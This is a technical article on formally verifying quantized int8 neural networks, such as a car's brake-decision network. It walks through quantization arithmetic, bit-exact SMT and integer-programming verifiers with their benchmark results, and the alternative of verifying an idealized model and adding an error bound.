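# Verifying the Integer Neural Network a Car Runs, or an Idealized Model Plus Error Bounds

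## From a trained network to int8 code, and what a proof can be about

Formal verification of a neural network means trying to prove mathematically that the network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated region. This matters for a network that helps a car decide when to brake, because tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried.

The network in the car is rarely the one that the engineers trained. They train in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the usual computer approximation of real numbers. Before the network goes onto the vehicle's chip, a conversion program replaces its numbers with 8-bit integers (int8), which can take only 256 values. This step, called quantization, cuts the model to about a quarter of its size, and embedded chips do integer arithmetic faster and with less energy than floating-point arithmetic. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural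 Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) gives Tesla's Autopilot Hardware 3.0 as an example of a computer designed for 8-bit networks. According to *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022), Tesla's FSD chip stores all of a network's data and weights as 8-bit integers.

Rounding usually changes the function that the network computes by a little, so a proof has to be about one particular version of the network. One can reason directly about the integer computation, or reason about the exact mathematical function that the engineers had in mind and then bound the difference between it and the integer computation. Most of the differences between these approaches already appear in a single layer.

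### One layer in int8

Take a network with one neuron, which computes a brake score from two inputs:

score = 0.7·x1 − 0.4·x2

For example, x1 might be the strength with which a detector reports an obstacle, and x2 the strength of the evidence that the object is something harmless, such as a bridge. The car brakes while the score is above 0. Suppose the engineers require braking whenever x1 lies in [0.50, 1.00] and x2 in [0, 0.75]. The score is lowest where x1 is smallest and x2 is largest. There it equals 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05, so the requirement holds in exact arithmetic.

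The int8 version of this calculation goes back to Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*. Their scheme, which Google built into TensorFlow Lite, ties each stored integer q to a real number r by

r = S·(q − Z)

The scale S is a positive real number, the size of one integer step. The zero point Z is the integer that represents the real value 0, so 0 is always represented exactly. For the two inputs, let S be 1/128 and Z be −128. Then x1 = 0.50 becomes −64, and x2 = 0.75 becomes −32. The largest number this encoding can represent is 255/128, about 1.99. Clamping replaces an out-of-range value with the nearest end of the range, so anything larger becomes 127. The converter picks the scales from values recorded during training or calibration, so an input far outside those values may be clamped.

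Weights now follow a slightly different convention. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* (LiteRT is the present name of TensorFlow Lite) sets the zero point of every weight to 0, because a nonzero zero point would require an extra sum over the activations at every run, and limits weights to integers from −127 to 127. If the converter maps the largest weight, 0.7, to 127, the scale is 0.7/127, about 0.00551. The other weight, −0.4, then lands on −72.57 and rounds to −73, which stands for −0.4024. Jacob and colleagues used one scale for a whole array of weights and found that this worked poorly when the ranges of different output channels differed by a factor of more than 100, because the channels with small weights had only a few integer steps. Google's specification addresses this with a separate scale for each channel.

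The chip now multiplies and adds. It subtracts the zero point from each input integer, which gives 64 and 96, and forms

127·64 − 73·96 = 8128 − 7008 = 1120

The sum, 1120, is too large for an 8-bit register, so it goes into a 32-bit accumulator. With weights up to 127 in size and shifted inputs up to 255, the accumulator can hold the sum of 66,311 products without overflowing, which is more than enough for ordinary layers. A real layer would also add a bias, a constant stored as a 32-bit integer in the accumulator's scale. That scale is the product of the input and weight scales, so 1120 stands for about 0.0482. Rounding −0.4 has already introduced an error of 0.0018.

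The next layer expects 8-bit inputs, so the chip has to bring the wide sum back to 8 bits. This step, requantization, multiplies the sum by

M = (input scale × weight scale) / output scale

and then rounds, adds the output zero point and clamps. With an output scale of 1/256 and an output zero point of −128, M is about 0.01102. M is not an integer, and Jacob and colleagues avoid floating point by writing it as M0·2^(−n) with M0 between 0.5 and 1. Here n is 6 and M0 is about 0.7055, and the converter stores M0 as the 32-bit integer nearest to 2^31·M0, which is 1,515,075,078. At run time the chip does one integer multiplication and one right shift. The result is 12.35, which rounds to 12, and adding the zero point gives −116. Decoded, that is 12/256 = 0.046875.

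The score has changed from 0.05 to 0.046875, partly because of the weight and partly because of the final rounding. Most networks follow each layer with an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Since −128 stands for 0 in this output, the last clamp's lower limit of −128 already has the same effect, so Jacob and colleagues merge the clamp and the activation function.

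The code also needs a rule for rounding ties. Jacob and colleagues give the example of −12 divided by 8, which is −1.5. An ARM shift instruction rounds this up to −1, but their scheme requires −2. The resulting upward bias noticeably reduced accuracy.

A deep network repeats all this in every layer, and each layer receives the rounding errors of the one before. Engineers often simulate the rounding in the forward pass during training so that the network adapts to it, and the average effect is then small. In Jacob and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of a 50-layer image classifier (ResNet-50) fell from 76.4% to 74.9%. But an average over test images does not show what happens at the one corner of the input region where the score has only 0.05 to spare.

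### Four objects under one name

"The network" can mean any of four things, and a proof about one does not automatically apply to the others.

The *idealized model* is the network as a mathematical function, computed in exact real arithmetic. Its score is 0.05 at the critical corner.

The *float model* is the same network in floating-point arithmetic, usually 32-bit. Neither 0.7 nor 0.4 has an exact 32-bit representation, and the score at the corner comes out as 0.04999998, or as 0.04999999 on a processor that multiplies and adds with a single rounding. The order of additions can also change the result. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give the example that, in double precision, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 equals 0 but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 equals 1.

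The *integer model* is the quantized network as specified: integer weights, integer activations, multipliers, shifts, and a stated rounding rule. Its score is −116, which represents 0.046875. Integer sums do not depend on the order of addition as long as nothing overflows, so two people who write down the same integer model will get exactly the same output.

The *deployed artifact* is the compiled program and data that run on the vehicle's chip. The toolchain, which consists of the converter, compiler, libraries and drivers, produces it from the trained network. The artifact should compute the integer model exactly, but sometimes it does not.

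How much the last two can differ depends on who wrote the specification. Google tells hardware makers that it accepts slight deviations that make an implementation "not bit-exact", and it offers tests with tolerances for each operation but no hard guarantee. Arm's *TOSA Specification License*, which defines a common set of tensor operations for many kinds of processor, is stricter. It defines requantization in a short piece of integer pseudo-code (multiply, add a rounding term, shift), and a compliant implementation has to match the specified integer results exactly. But Arm acknowledges that its conformance tests are not exhaustive, so an implementation can pass them and still be wrong somewhere.

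The integer model depends on the toolchain that produces it. Google's scheme gives activations a zero point. NVIDIA's *Working with Quantized Types*, part of the TensorRT documentation, describes a scheme that centres both weights and activations on zero and typically needs only a scale. Converting the same float model with both schemes produces two integer models, each with its own rounding errors.

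Henzinger and colleagues formalize this by treating "real numbers", "32-bit floats" and "k-bit integers" as three interpretations of a network f. Each interpretation turns the same weights into a different function, so a claim like "the network is safe" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the interpretation.

### What a verifier has to show

With an interpretation fixed, the verification problem has a simple shape. One condition describes the inputs of interest and another describes the acceptable outputs, and the task is to show that

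for every input x that meets the input condition, the output of the network at x meets the output condition.

Robustness is the property researchers study most. It requires every input within a small distance ε of a given example to receive the same class as the example. Szász and colleagues reduce this to a sign check by adding a final layer that subtracts each rival class's score from the right class's score, then checking whether all the differences are at least 0 throughout the region. The brake requirement is already a sign check, except that the value must be strictly greater than 0.

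Translating a property from the idealized model to the integer model takes some care. In the integer model, "the score is above 0" becomes "the output integer is greater than −128". If the engineers had asked only for a score of at least 0, the integer version would be true for any weights, because this output encoding clamps negative scores to 0. A verifier would prove it immediately, but the proof would be worthless. Szász and colleagues point out more generally that the safe inputs of a deployed network are not simply the representable safe inputs of the idealized one, since a slightly negative output may round to 0.

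The brake example is small enough to check by brute force. Within the region, the first input takes 65 integer values and the second takes 97, giving 6,305 pairs. The smallest output among them is −116, so the requirement holds for the int8 model above. Brute force is infeasible for images. If every pixel of a 28-by-28 picture may go up or down by one grey level, there are up to 3^784 pictures to check, a number with 375 digits. Verifiers therefore either use a general-purpose solver or compute bounds that cover all the inputs at once.

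A verifier is *sound* if every property it reports as proved is true of the object it is meant to describe. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it proves every true property of that object. Neither property is much use alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A program that searches for a violation and reports "proved" whenever it finds none is complete, but it is wrong whenever the search misses a violation. Szász and colleagues observe that attack methods run on the deployed network are complete in this sense.

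A verifier for a car's neural network must be sound for the network the car actually runs. Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can be sound for the idealized model and unsound for the deployed network. Their constructions exploit the effects of order and precision in floating-point arithmetic. Integer sums avoid these effects, but rounding still makes an integer network differ from its idealized model.

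### More bits do not steadily help

Finer rounding does not always bring the integer model closer to safety, so a proof at one precision does not automatically cover higher ones. The brake score is a counterexample, even with only the weights rounded and everything else exact.

| Weights rounded to multiples of | Rounded weights | Lowest score in the region | Stays above 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no rounding) | 0.7, −0.4 | 0.05 | yes |
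| 1/4 | 0.75, −0.5 | 0 | no |
| 1/8 | 0.75, −0.375 | 0.09375 | yes |
| 1/16 | 0.6875, −0.375 | 0.0625 | yes |
| 1/32 | 0.6875, −0.40625 | 0.0390625 | yes |

With multiples of 1/4, the second weight grows in size from 0.4 to 0.5, which lowers the score at the critical corner by 0.075, while the increase in the first weight raises it by only 0.025. Both roundings raise the score at 1/8 but lower it at 1/32, where the minimum falls below that of the idealized model. The largest possible error shrinks with every added bit, but the sign of the actual error depends on where 0.7 and 0.4 fall between grid points. If the requirement had been a score above 0.07, only the version with multiples of 1/8 would satisfy it, and all the other versions in the table would violate it, including the idealized model.

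Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, established this for networks in 2020, first with a constructed example and then with a trained classifier. Their arithmetic is simpler than Jacob and colleagues': all numbers are multiples of 2^(−F), where F is the number of fractional bits, and each layer drops the surplus digits by a right shift. (They describe this as rounding toward zero, yet the arithmetic shift in their solver formula takes −1.5 to −2. It is easy to be vague about an integer model.)

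The constructed network has one input, four hidden neurons and two outputs. Its weights are multiples of 1/2, so the versions with one, two and three fractional bits all store them without error, and any disagreement between the versions comes from shortening intermediate results. Around the input 3/2, with changes of up to 1 allowed, the versions with one and three fractional bits keep their class everywhere, but the version with two changes its answer at 5/2. Around the input 9/2, with changes of up to 2 allowed, only the version with two fractional bits is robust. The version with three happens to agree with exact arithmetic, so the idealized model gives the wrong answer about the version with two fractional bits in both cases.

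For the second experiment, they trained an 890-neuron classifier on MNIST, a standard set of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits, and reached 94.7% accuracy in floating point. They converted it to versions with 6 to 10 bits, leaving the inputs at 8 bits. They then tested whether any change of at most 1 per pixel (for the first 200 test images) or at most 2 (for the next 100) could alter the class. They checked each integer version with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be satisfied, and included every bit of the arithmetic in the formula. They checked the idealized model with Reluplex, a verifier for real-valued networks. At least one method ran out of time on 56 images, which left 244.

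| Bits | Integer model robust | Idealized robust, integer attackable | Idealized attackable, integer robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 69.7% | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 86.5% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 88.9% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The idealized model was robust on 91.4% of the images. In the first column of results, robustness never falls as bits are added, so the common intuition is right on average. It fails on some individual images, however. Giacobbe and colleagues found images on which the 7-bit network is robust and the 9-bit and 10-bit networks are not. They do not say how many, but by their percentages it is at most five of the 244. Each must be either one of the four images on which the 7-bit network is robust and the idealized model is attackable, or the one image on which the idealized model is robust and the 9-bit network is attackable.

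The third column matters more for a safety case. At 8 bits, 7 of the 223 images on which the idealized model is robust admit an attack on the integer network. Applying a proof about the idealized model to the integer network without further argument would give a false conclusion for those seven. The rate for a present-day int8 converter may well be lower, because the 8-bit network in this experiment has four fractional bits and so rounds its weights to multiples of 1/16, much coarser than the step of 0.7/127 in the brake layer. The experiment also covers only one small network, and the count omits images that timed out. Still, one counterexample is enough to show that robustness of the idealized model does not by itself imply robustness of the integer network, and there is still one at 10 bits.

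Counterexamples do not carry over reliably either. At 10 bits, 20% of the attacks that Reluplex found on the idealized model failed on the integer network.

Henzinger and colleagues conclude that verifying the real-valued or floating-point network gives no formal guarantee about the quantized one. This is true of the proof alone, but a proof combined with a bound on how far the two networks can differ could still provide one.

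One route, bit-exact verification, therefore proves the property directly for the integer model, with its stated rounding and clamping. The other proves the property for the idealized model with some margin (0.05 for the brake score), then proves that the two models' outputs differ by less than that margin throughout the region. The proven limit on this difference is called a deviation bound.

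## The case for verifying the integer model directly

If a car's chip computes with 8-bit integers, the most direct proof is about those integers. Henzinger and colleagues reach this view by examining an assumption behind most verifiers, which analyze exact arithmetic and treat 32-bit floating point as close enough for the difference not to matter. That assumption sometimes fails, but it is a reasonable starting point. With only 4 to 8 bits, the network plainly computes a different function from its exact-arithmetic version, so a verifier for a quantized network has to model the rounding itself.

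*QVIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons against proving a property of the idealized model and then bounding the quantized network's deviation from it. Tools that compare two networks are incomplete, so they may raise a false alarm about a safe quantized network. Quantization also makes some non-robust networks robust. For these networks, the proof fails however tight the bound is, because the idealized model does not meet the requirement. The brake score with its weights in eighths is an example when the requirement is a score above 0.07.

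This loss is probably small for int8, since Giacobbe and colleagues saw it on only 0.4% of their images at 8 bits. Incompleteness seems more serious, because a proof through the idealized model also fails wherever the margin is smaller than the deviation bound.

The integer model is also convenient to reason about. Its inputs, weights and intermediate values all come from finite sets, and every operation has exactly one correct result, so a formula can describe the whole computation exactly. If a solver finds a violation, it returns a list of integers that an engineer can feed to the network on a test bench. By contrast, attacks on the idealized model sometimes fail on the integer network. However, even a counterexample that works on the integer network may be a picture that no camera would produce.

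### The brake requirement as a formula

An SMT solver proves a property by searching for a violation. Its input formula describes the allowed inputs, the network's arithmetic, and the negation of the property. Any assignment of values that satisfies the formula is a counterexample. If the solver shows that none exists, the property holds for every allowed input.

Take the brake score with its weights rounded to quarters, 0.75 and −0.5, and let the inputs come in steps of 1/4 as well. Counted in quarters, the first input X1 runs from 2 to 4 and the second input X2 from 0 to 3, which makes 12 possible inputs. The weights become 3 and −2, and the sum S counts sixteenths. The engineers require S > 0, so the formula is

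2 ≤ X1 ≤ 4, 0 ≤ X2 ≤ 3, S = 3·X1 − 2·X2, S ≤ 0

Since 3·X1 is at least 6 and 2·X2 is at most 6, S is never negative, and it equals 0 only at X1 = 2 and X2 = 3. The solver returns (2, 3) as the counterexample, which decodes to x1 = 0.50 and x2 = 0.75. At this critical corner, the score is exactly 0 and the car does not brake.

With weights and inputs in eighths, the sum becomes 6·X1 − 3·X2, where X1 runs from 4 to 8 and X2 from 0 to 6. Its smallest value is 24 − 18 = 6, so no assignment makes S ≤ 0. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable, which proves the requirement for all 35 inputs.

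A real layer also shifts and clamps. In Henzinger and colleagues' integer model, each layer shifts its sum right by a fixed number of bits, which discards the remainder, and then clamps the result to a range that starts at 0. Suppose the quarter-weight brake layer has to hand on its score in quarters, as a 3-bit number. S counts sixteenths, so the layer shifts by two bits:

T = S/4, rounded down; Y = T, clamped to the range 0 to 7

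The requirement is now Y > 0, and three of the 12 inputs violate it. One is (2, 3) again. The others are (2, 2) and (3, 3), whose sums, 2 and 3, represent the positive scores 0.125 and 0.1875. The shift rounds both sums down to 0, so a proof that left out the shift would miss these two violations.

The solver works with bit-vectors, which are integers of a fixed width. Boolector, the solver that Henzinger and colleagues used, begins with a fast local search for a satisfying assignment. If that fails, it uses bit-blasting, which turns every bit of every number into a true-or-false variable and every addition into the logic gates of an adder circuit. A SAT solver, a program for formulas made only of true-or-false variables, then finds a satisfying assignment or proves that none exists. The brake formula is trivial for a SAT solver, but a network with 784 inputs and dozens of neurons produces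 a very large formula, and each clamp adds "if" choices that the solver may have to explore both ways.

### Shrinking the formula

Giacobbe and colleagues had already written whole networks as bit-vector formulas of this kind. Henzinger and colleagues kept the approach and made the formulas smaller. Before calling the solver, they bound the values each neuron can take by propagating intervals through the network layer by layer. For the quarter-weight brake layer, the sum S ranges from 3·2 − 2·3 = 0 to 3·4 − 2·0 = 12.

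The intervals are exact for a single neuron but become loose deeper in the network, because they do not record how neurons depend on each other. If x lies between 0 and 1 and two neurons compute x and 1 − x, their sum is always 1, but adding their intervals gives a range of 0 to 2. Henzinger and colleagues did not use tighter descriptions, partly because these work less well when a neuron's output has an upper limit as well as a lower one. Those output limits also keep the intervals from growing without end.

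The intervals allow two simplifications. *Dead-branch removal* deletes any "if" that can never apply. In the brake layer, S is at most 12, so T lies between 0 and 3. The clamp to the range 0 to 7 therefore never acts, and the formula can use Y = T. *Minimum bit allocation* gives each sum only as many bits as its interval needs. Without the interval, a sum of n products of k-bit numbers needs 2k + log2(n) + 1 bits. This is 27 bits for an 8-bit neuron with 784 inputs, and 8 bits for the brake sum if all its numbers have 3 bits. Because the brake sum never exceeds 12, 5 bits are enough.

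The remaining simplification, *redundancy elimination*, removes redundant multiplications. A neuron sends its output to many neurons in the next layer, and with coarse weights some of the multiplications are the same. If weights are spread evenly over the 256 values of an 8-bit number, any two match with a probability of about 0.4%, so a neuron that feeds 64 others has about eight matching pairs. The solver can also derive some products from related ones with little extra work. For example, 6·x is 3·x shifted left by one bit.

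Henzinger and colleagues tested the result on a 6-bit MNIST classifier trained with simulated rounding, which had layers of 784, 64, 32 and 10 neurons and 52,650 parameters. For each instance, they checked whether changing each pixel by up to a given number of grey levels, the attack radius, could alter the class assigned to one test image. They ran the earlier encoding with the same SAT solver.

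| Attack radius | Instances | Solved with the earlier encoding | Solved with the simplifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 92 | 99 |
| 2 | 99 | 20 | 94 |
| 3 | 96 | 2 | 71 |
| 4 | 97 | 1 | 54 |

The median time fell from 2,798 seconds to 5. Each median covers only the instances that method solved, and the earlier encoding solved mostly easy ones, so the true gap is larger. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of equally small pictures of clothing, the simplified formulas solved 76 of 87 instances at radius 1 and 18 of 44 at radius 4. The earlier encoding solved 44 at radius 1 and none at radius 4.

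Henzinger and colleagues switched off their simplifications one at a time to find out which mattered. Almost all the progress came from dead-branch removal, which proves in advance that most clamps never act. With all the simplifications on, they solved 318 of the 391 MNIST instances in 7.9 hours of total running time. They still solved 316 without redundancy elimination, and 315 without minimum bit allocation, the latter in 5.1 hours. Without dead-branch removal they solved 88, fewer than the 115 solved by the earlier encoding with no simplifications, so the other two made results worse on their own. Henzinger and colleagues suspect that these two tie the variables together in ways that hinder Boolector's local search.

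### Rounding as linear constraints

A sum of products with fixed weights is a linear expression, which suggests a different kind of solver. An integer linear program (ILP) is the problem of finding integers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, and a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) allows some variables to be real numbers. But rounding and clamping are not linear. Three groups handled them in three different ways, all using the commercial solver Gurobi.

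Mistry, Saha and Biswas (2022), in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, express a right shift with two inequalities. If η is the sum after division and ζ is the integer that the chip should produce, they require

η − c ≤ ζ ≤ η

with a constant c slightly below 1. Shifting 55 right by two bits, for example, gives η = 13.75. With c = 0.75, ζ must lie between 13 and 13.75, and 13 is the only integer there. The constant needs care. With c = 0.5 the range would run from 13.25 to 13.75, which contains no integer, so the constraints would have no solution for this input. But "no solution" is exactly how the method reports a proof, so a badly chosen constant could hide a real violation. For B-bit numbers they recommend c = 1 − 2^(−2B), which is large enough for every shift in the network.

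They also include input conversion in the proof. In one of their examples, the first input ranges from 2.09375 to 3, and the output must be at least 2.09375. The floating-point network satisfies this requirement. In steps of 1/16, however, the conversion rounds the input's lower limit down to 2.0625, and the smallest possible output is also 2.0625, which is below the required minimum.

Zhang and colleagues treat a rounded and clamped neuron as a staircase, and give each step a variable that is either 0 or 1. One of their example neurons computes z = (9·x1 − 20·x2)/16 and rounds it to a whole number y from 0 to 63. With x1 between 6 and 14 and x2 between 0 and 6, z is at most 7.875, so interval analysis leaves only the values 0 to 8. Nine variables v0 to v8 then suffice instead of 64:

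v0 + v1 + … + v8 = 1

y = 0·v0 + 1·v1 + … + 8·v8

z < 0.5·v0 + 1.5·v1 + … + 7.5·v7 + M·v8

z ≥ −M·v0 + 0.5·v1 + 1.5·v2 + … + 7.5·v8

M is a very large number that leaves the two outermost steps open-ended. The first line selects one step, the second sets the output, and the inequalities force z to lie on the selected step. At x1 = 10 and x2 = 2, z is 3.125, which lies between 2.5 and 3.5, so only v3 can be 1 and y is 3.

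An 8-bit neuron may need up to 256 such variables. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, avoid this by treating the rounded value as an integer variable and requiring it to lie within half a step of the scaled sum. A clamp then takes four 0-or-1 variables, whatever the bit width. Their encoding is also the only one of the three that handles zero points and scales that are not powers of two, so it can express the int8 brake layer. Write U and V for the two inputs after subtracting the zero point. The requantization factor of this layer, about 0.01102, is exactly 7/635. The program is

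64 ≤ U ≤ 128, 0 ≤ V ≤ 96, S = 127·U − 73·V

Y − (7/635)·S ≤ 0.5

(7/635)·S − Y ≤ 0.5 − ε

Y ≤ 0

Y is the output before the zero point of −128 is added back, and the last line states the violation, Y ≤ 0. The clamp can be omitted because it never acts in this region. S is at least 1120, so the scaled sum is at least 12.35 and Y is at least 12. This contradicts Y ≤ 0, so the int8 layer meets the requirement.

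The small constant ε is needed because such solvers cannot express "strictly less than". It must be smaller than the smallest distance between any scaled sum and a rounding boundary. In Zhang and colleagues' example neuron, every z is a multiple of 1/16, so any ε below 0.0625 works. In the int8 brake layer, the smallest distance is 1/1270, or about 0.0008. Scales in trained networks are not such simple fractions. If a sum can take a million different values, some will usually fall within about a millionth of a boundary.

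That is roughly the precision of the solver. As Mistry and colleagues note, MILP solvers compute in floating point, and by default Gurobi accepts constraint violations of up to 10^(−6). Large values of M make this worse. If the solver accepts 0.99999 as 1 and M is a million, a constraint can be off by 10. So an encoding that is exact on paper may not be exact when the solver runs. Running the integer network on a counterexample shows whether it is real, but a false "no solution" provides no input to test. Bit-vector solvers avoid this problem because they reason in exact logic, and many SAT solvers can write out a proof for an independent program to check. For a safety case, this is a good reason to prefer the slower bit-vector method where it finishes.

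### What the integer programs solved

They are certainly faster. Zhang and colleagues compared their tool, QVIP, with Henzinger and colleagues' SMT tool on 6-bit networks, allowing two hours per task. Each cell gives the share of tasks solved by the SMT tool, then by QVIP.

| Network | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-64-10 | 100% / 100% | 93.9% / 100% | 72.9% / 100% | 54.6% / 100% |
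| 784-100-10 | 83.7% / 100% | 22% / 97% | 4.2% / 96.9% | 0% / 87.9% |
| 784-64-32-10 | 42% / 100% | 6.1% / 95.9% | 0% / 50% | 0% / 24.5% |

QVIP ran on 28 processor threads in this comparison and the SMT tool can use only one, but on a single thread QVIP's shares were at most about ten percentage points lower. On the tasks both tools solved, QVIP was about a hundred times faster.

It is unclear which network the earlier experiment used. The SMT results in the first row are almost identical to those Henzinger and colleagues published, and Zhang and colleagues list this network as one that the earlier group had released. But Zhang and colleagues give it a single hidden layer of 64 neurons, whereas Henzinger and colleagues describe a second one of 32. The parameter count of 52,650 fits the two-layer description. If Zhang and colleagues' listing is right, the well-known result concerns the easier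 network, and the last row shows the effect of the extra layer, with the SMT tool dropping from 100% to 42% at radius 1.

The most encouraging result for int8 is that 8-bit networks were often easier to verify than 6-bit ones. On the 784-64-32-10 network at radius 6, QVIP solved 4% of the tasks at 6 bits and all of them at 8 bits, in half a second on average. This is probably because the 8-bit networks were more robust. Tasks are hardest near the radius at which the network first fails, and that radius was larger for the 8-bit networks. At radius 30, QVIP solved only 74.5% of the 8-bit tasks, the same share as at 6 bits. All these networks have fewer than 900 neurons, most of them inputs.

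Mistry and colleagues also tried larger networks, including one with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and another with ten hidden layers of ten neurons. They report that their method usually ran about ten times faster than the bit-vector tools on instances both could solve.

Huang and colleagues went furthest with ordinary int8. They trained MNIST networks and converted them with the default static quantization of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. Their largest had two hidden layers of 512 neurons and, by its dimensions, about 670,000 parameters. With 30 minutes for each image, their tool, EQV, reached these verdicts on it:

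| Radius | Proved robust | Attack found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88% | 1% | 11% |
| 8 | 16% | 2% | 82% |
| 12 | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| 16 | 0% | 22% | 78% |

Vision systems commonly use convolutional networks. On a small one, with a single convolutional layer of four channels, EQV left at most 3% of the images undecided at any of these radii. EQV also did better in a separate comparison with QVIP, but Huang and colleagues offer that comparison only for reference, because the two tools support different quantization schemes and so were run on different networks.

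The exact solver contributed surprisingly little to these results. On the largest network at radius 4, with five minutes per image, the integer program alone ran out of time on 97 of 100 images. When Huang and colleagues first computed bounds for every neuron, timeouts fell to 16. These bounds treat each rounding as an unknown shift of up to half a step and each clamp as a pair of ReLUs, so existing techniques for real-valued networks can handle them. The bounds are incomplete but sound for the integer model, so a proof from bounds alone applies to it directly.

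At large radii most networks fail, so a fast search for attacks helps. Such a search follows the network's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input changes the output most. Rounding makes this gradient zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore use a copy of the network that includes rounding when computing the output but omits it when computing the gradient. On a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons at radius 16, this cut the number of unfinished images from 99 to 50. Using twenty parallel threads improved results by less than 10%, and longer time limits helped EQV only slightly. The hard cases are at intermediate radii, where bounds are too loose to prove robustness and attacks are too rare to find.

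### Checking a program instead of a model

All these tools read a description of the network and build their own constraints from it. *QNNVerifier* (Song, Manino and colleagues, 2021) starts from program code instead. It converts a trained network into a program in C, a language common in embedded systems. The engineer adds one line that states an assumption about the inputs, such as x1 between 0.5 and 1.0, and another that asserts a property of the output, such as score > 0. A separate program analyses the code and inserts the range of each neuron as a further assumption. ESBMC, a model checker for C, then translates the resulting program into a formula and passes it to an SMT solver.

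The tool accepts any property that fits into a line of C, as well as activation functions that the integer programs cannot handle. It replaces curved functions such as the sigmoid with look-up tables whose error is at most 0.002. Song and colleagues call a network that passes "safe and ready to be deployed". That follows only if the vehicle runs this same program with the same tables, and a car with a dedicated accelerator will normally run something else.

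The arithmetic also differs from int8. The user chooses how many bits go before and after the binary point, and the whole network has to use that one format. In the code Song and colleagues print, the program converts each product back to this format before adding it to the sum. An int8 chip adds the full products in a 32-bit accumulator and rounds once at the end.

A small example from the paper behind the tool shows how much such choices matter. Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, take a network that computes

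ReLU(2·x1 − 3·x2) + ReLU(x1 + 4·x2)

and require an output of at least 2.7 at x1 = 0.749 and x2 = 0.498. In exact arithmetic the output is 2.745. With six fractional bits it drops to about 2.687, which violates the requirement. This is what happens when the conversion rounds both inputs down, to 47/64 and 31/64. If it rounded them to the nearest step, they would become 0.75 and 0.5, the output would be 2.75, and the requirement would hold. "Six fractional bits" is therefore not yet a specification. The rounding rule decides the verdict.

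Sena and colleagues ran 52 test cases and verified networks with hundreds of neurons in less than an hour. On AcasXu, a set of small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, QNNVerifier was faster than Marabou and about as fast as Neurify, two verifiers for real-valued networks. Song and colleagues give the AcasXu network six layers of 300 neurons, but their code listing shows 50 neurons in a layer. Sena and colleagues also found that using more bits per number slowed verification only below 16 bits and only for some properties. These results are better than one might expect, since Henzinger and colleagues proved that integer networks are harder in theory to verify than real-valued ones, but they come from small networks.

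### Which integer arithmetic each tool models

"Bit-exact" means exact with respect to the arithmetic that a tool's builders wrote down. That arithmetic differs from tool to tool.

| Tool | Scales and zero points | Rounding after the sum | Largest fully connected network tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henzinger and colleagues (SMT) | powers of two, no zero point | down | 784-64-32-10, as they describe it |
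| Zhang and colleagues (ILP) | powers of two, no zero point | to nearest, ties up | 784-100-10 |
| Mistry and colleagues (MILP) | powers of two, can differ between neurons, no zero point | down | 784-256-256-10 |
| Huang and colleagues (ILP) | any scale, with zero points | to nearest, ties up | 784-512-512-10 |
| Song and colleagues (model checking) | one power of two for the whole network, no zero point | set by the C routines | AcasXu |

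Google's and NVIDIA's int8 schemes use arbitrary scales, so four of the five tools cannot represent the network that a standard converter produces unless the engineers restrict the scales to powers of two. This restriction saves a multiplication on a simple processor but makes the rounding coarser. The brake layer would have to store its weights in steps of 1/128 instead of 0.7/127, which is about 1/181.

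Huang and colleagues present their encoding as the first to capture precisely the quantization that popular frameworks use. It captures the scales and zero points, but it is less clear that it gets the last bit right. Their formula multiplies the sum by a real number, whereas the scheme of Jacob and colleagues uses a 32-bit integer multiplier and a shift. It adds the bias after this scaling, whereas Jacob and colleagues add it to the accumulator before. It also rounds −1.5 up to −1, whereas they require −2. Each difference changes an output only when a value falls close to a rounding boundary, but a claim of bit-exactness has to cover those cases too. Adapting the encoding looks routine, since an integer multiplier is just another fixed factor, but someone would still have to do it for a proof about a particular car.

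It is easy to make mistakes when writing down the integer arithmetic. The general formula of Mistry and colleagues correctly clamps an 8-bit number at −128 and 127, but their worked examples clamp at −256 and 255, which would take nine bits. Anyone who built an encoder from the examples would prove theorems about a slightly different network. An easy safeguard is to run the encoded arithmetic and the converter's integer model on many inputs and check that every bit matches.

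These experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used small image classifiers or networks with few inputs, so their time limits show what was practical then. Research on integer models has continued since. For example, *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) considers attackers who change individual bits of a quantized network. *Is INT8 Portable?* (2026) addresses a separate question, measuring whether different embedded and automotive accelerators return the same integers for the same int8 network.

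## The case for verifying an idealized model and adding an error bound

Rounding and clamping cause much of the difficulty of a bit-exact proof. Verifying an idealized model keeps them out of the hard search and accounts for them afterwards with a bound e on how far the integer network can deviate from that model. This bound only has to be smaller than the idealized model's margin.

The search is easier without rounding because a network of linear layers and ReLUs is piecewise linear. Each ReLU neuron either passes on its sum or outputs 0. Once a verifier has fixed that choice for every neuron, the score is a linear function of the inputs, and linear programming finds its lowest value quickly. The verifier needs to try both choices only for neurons that can go either way within the input region. Many of the best tools for ReLU networks are based on linear programming. In an integer network,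 an 8-bit neuron can take up to 256 values, and its output is constant between rounding boundaries. Henzinger and colleagues point out that the number of these flat pieces grows exponentially with the number of bits, which makes linear programming extremely inefficient for integer networks.

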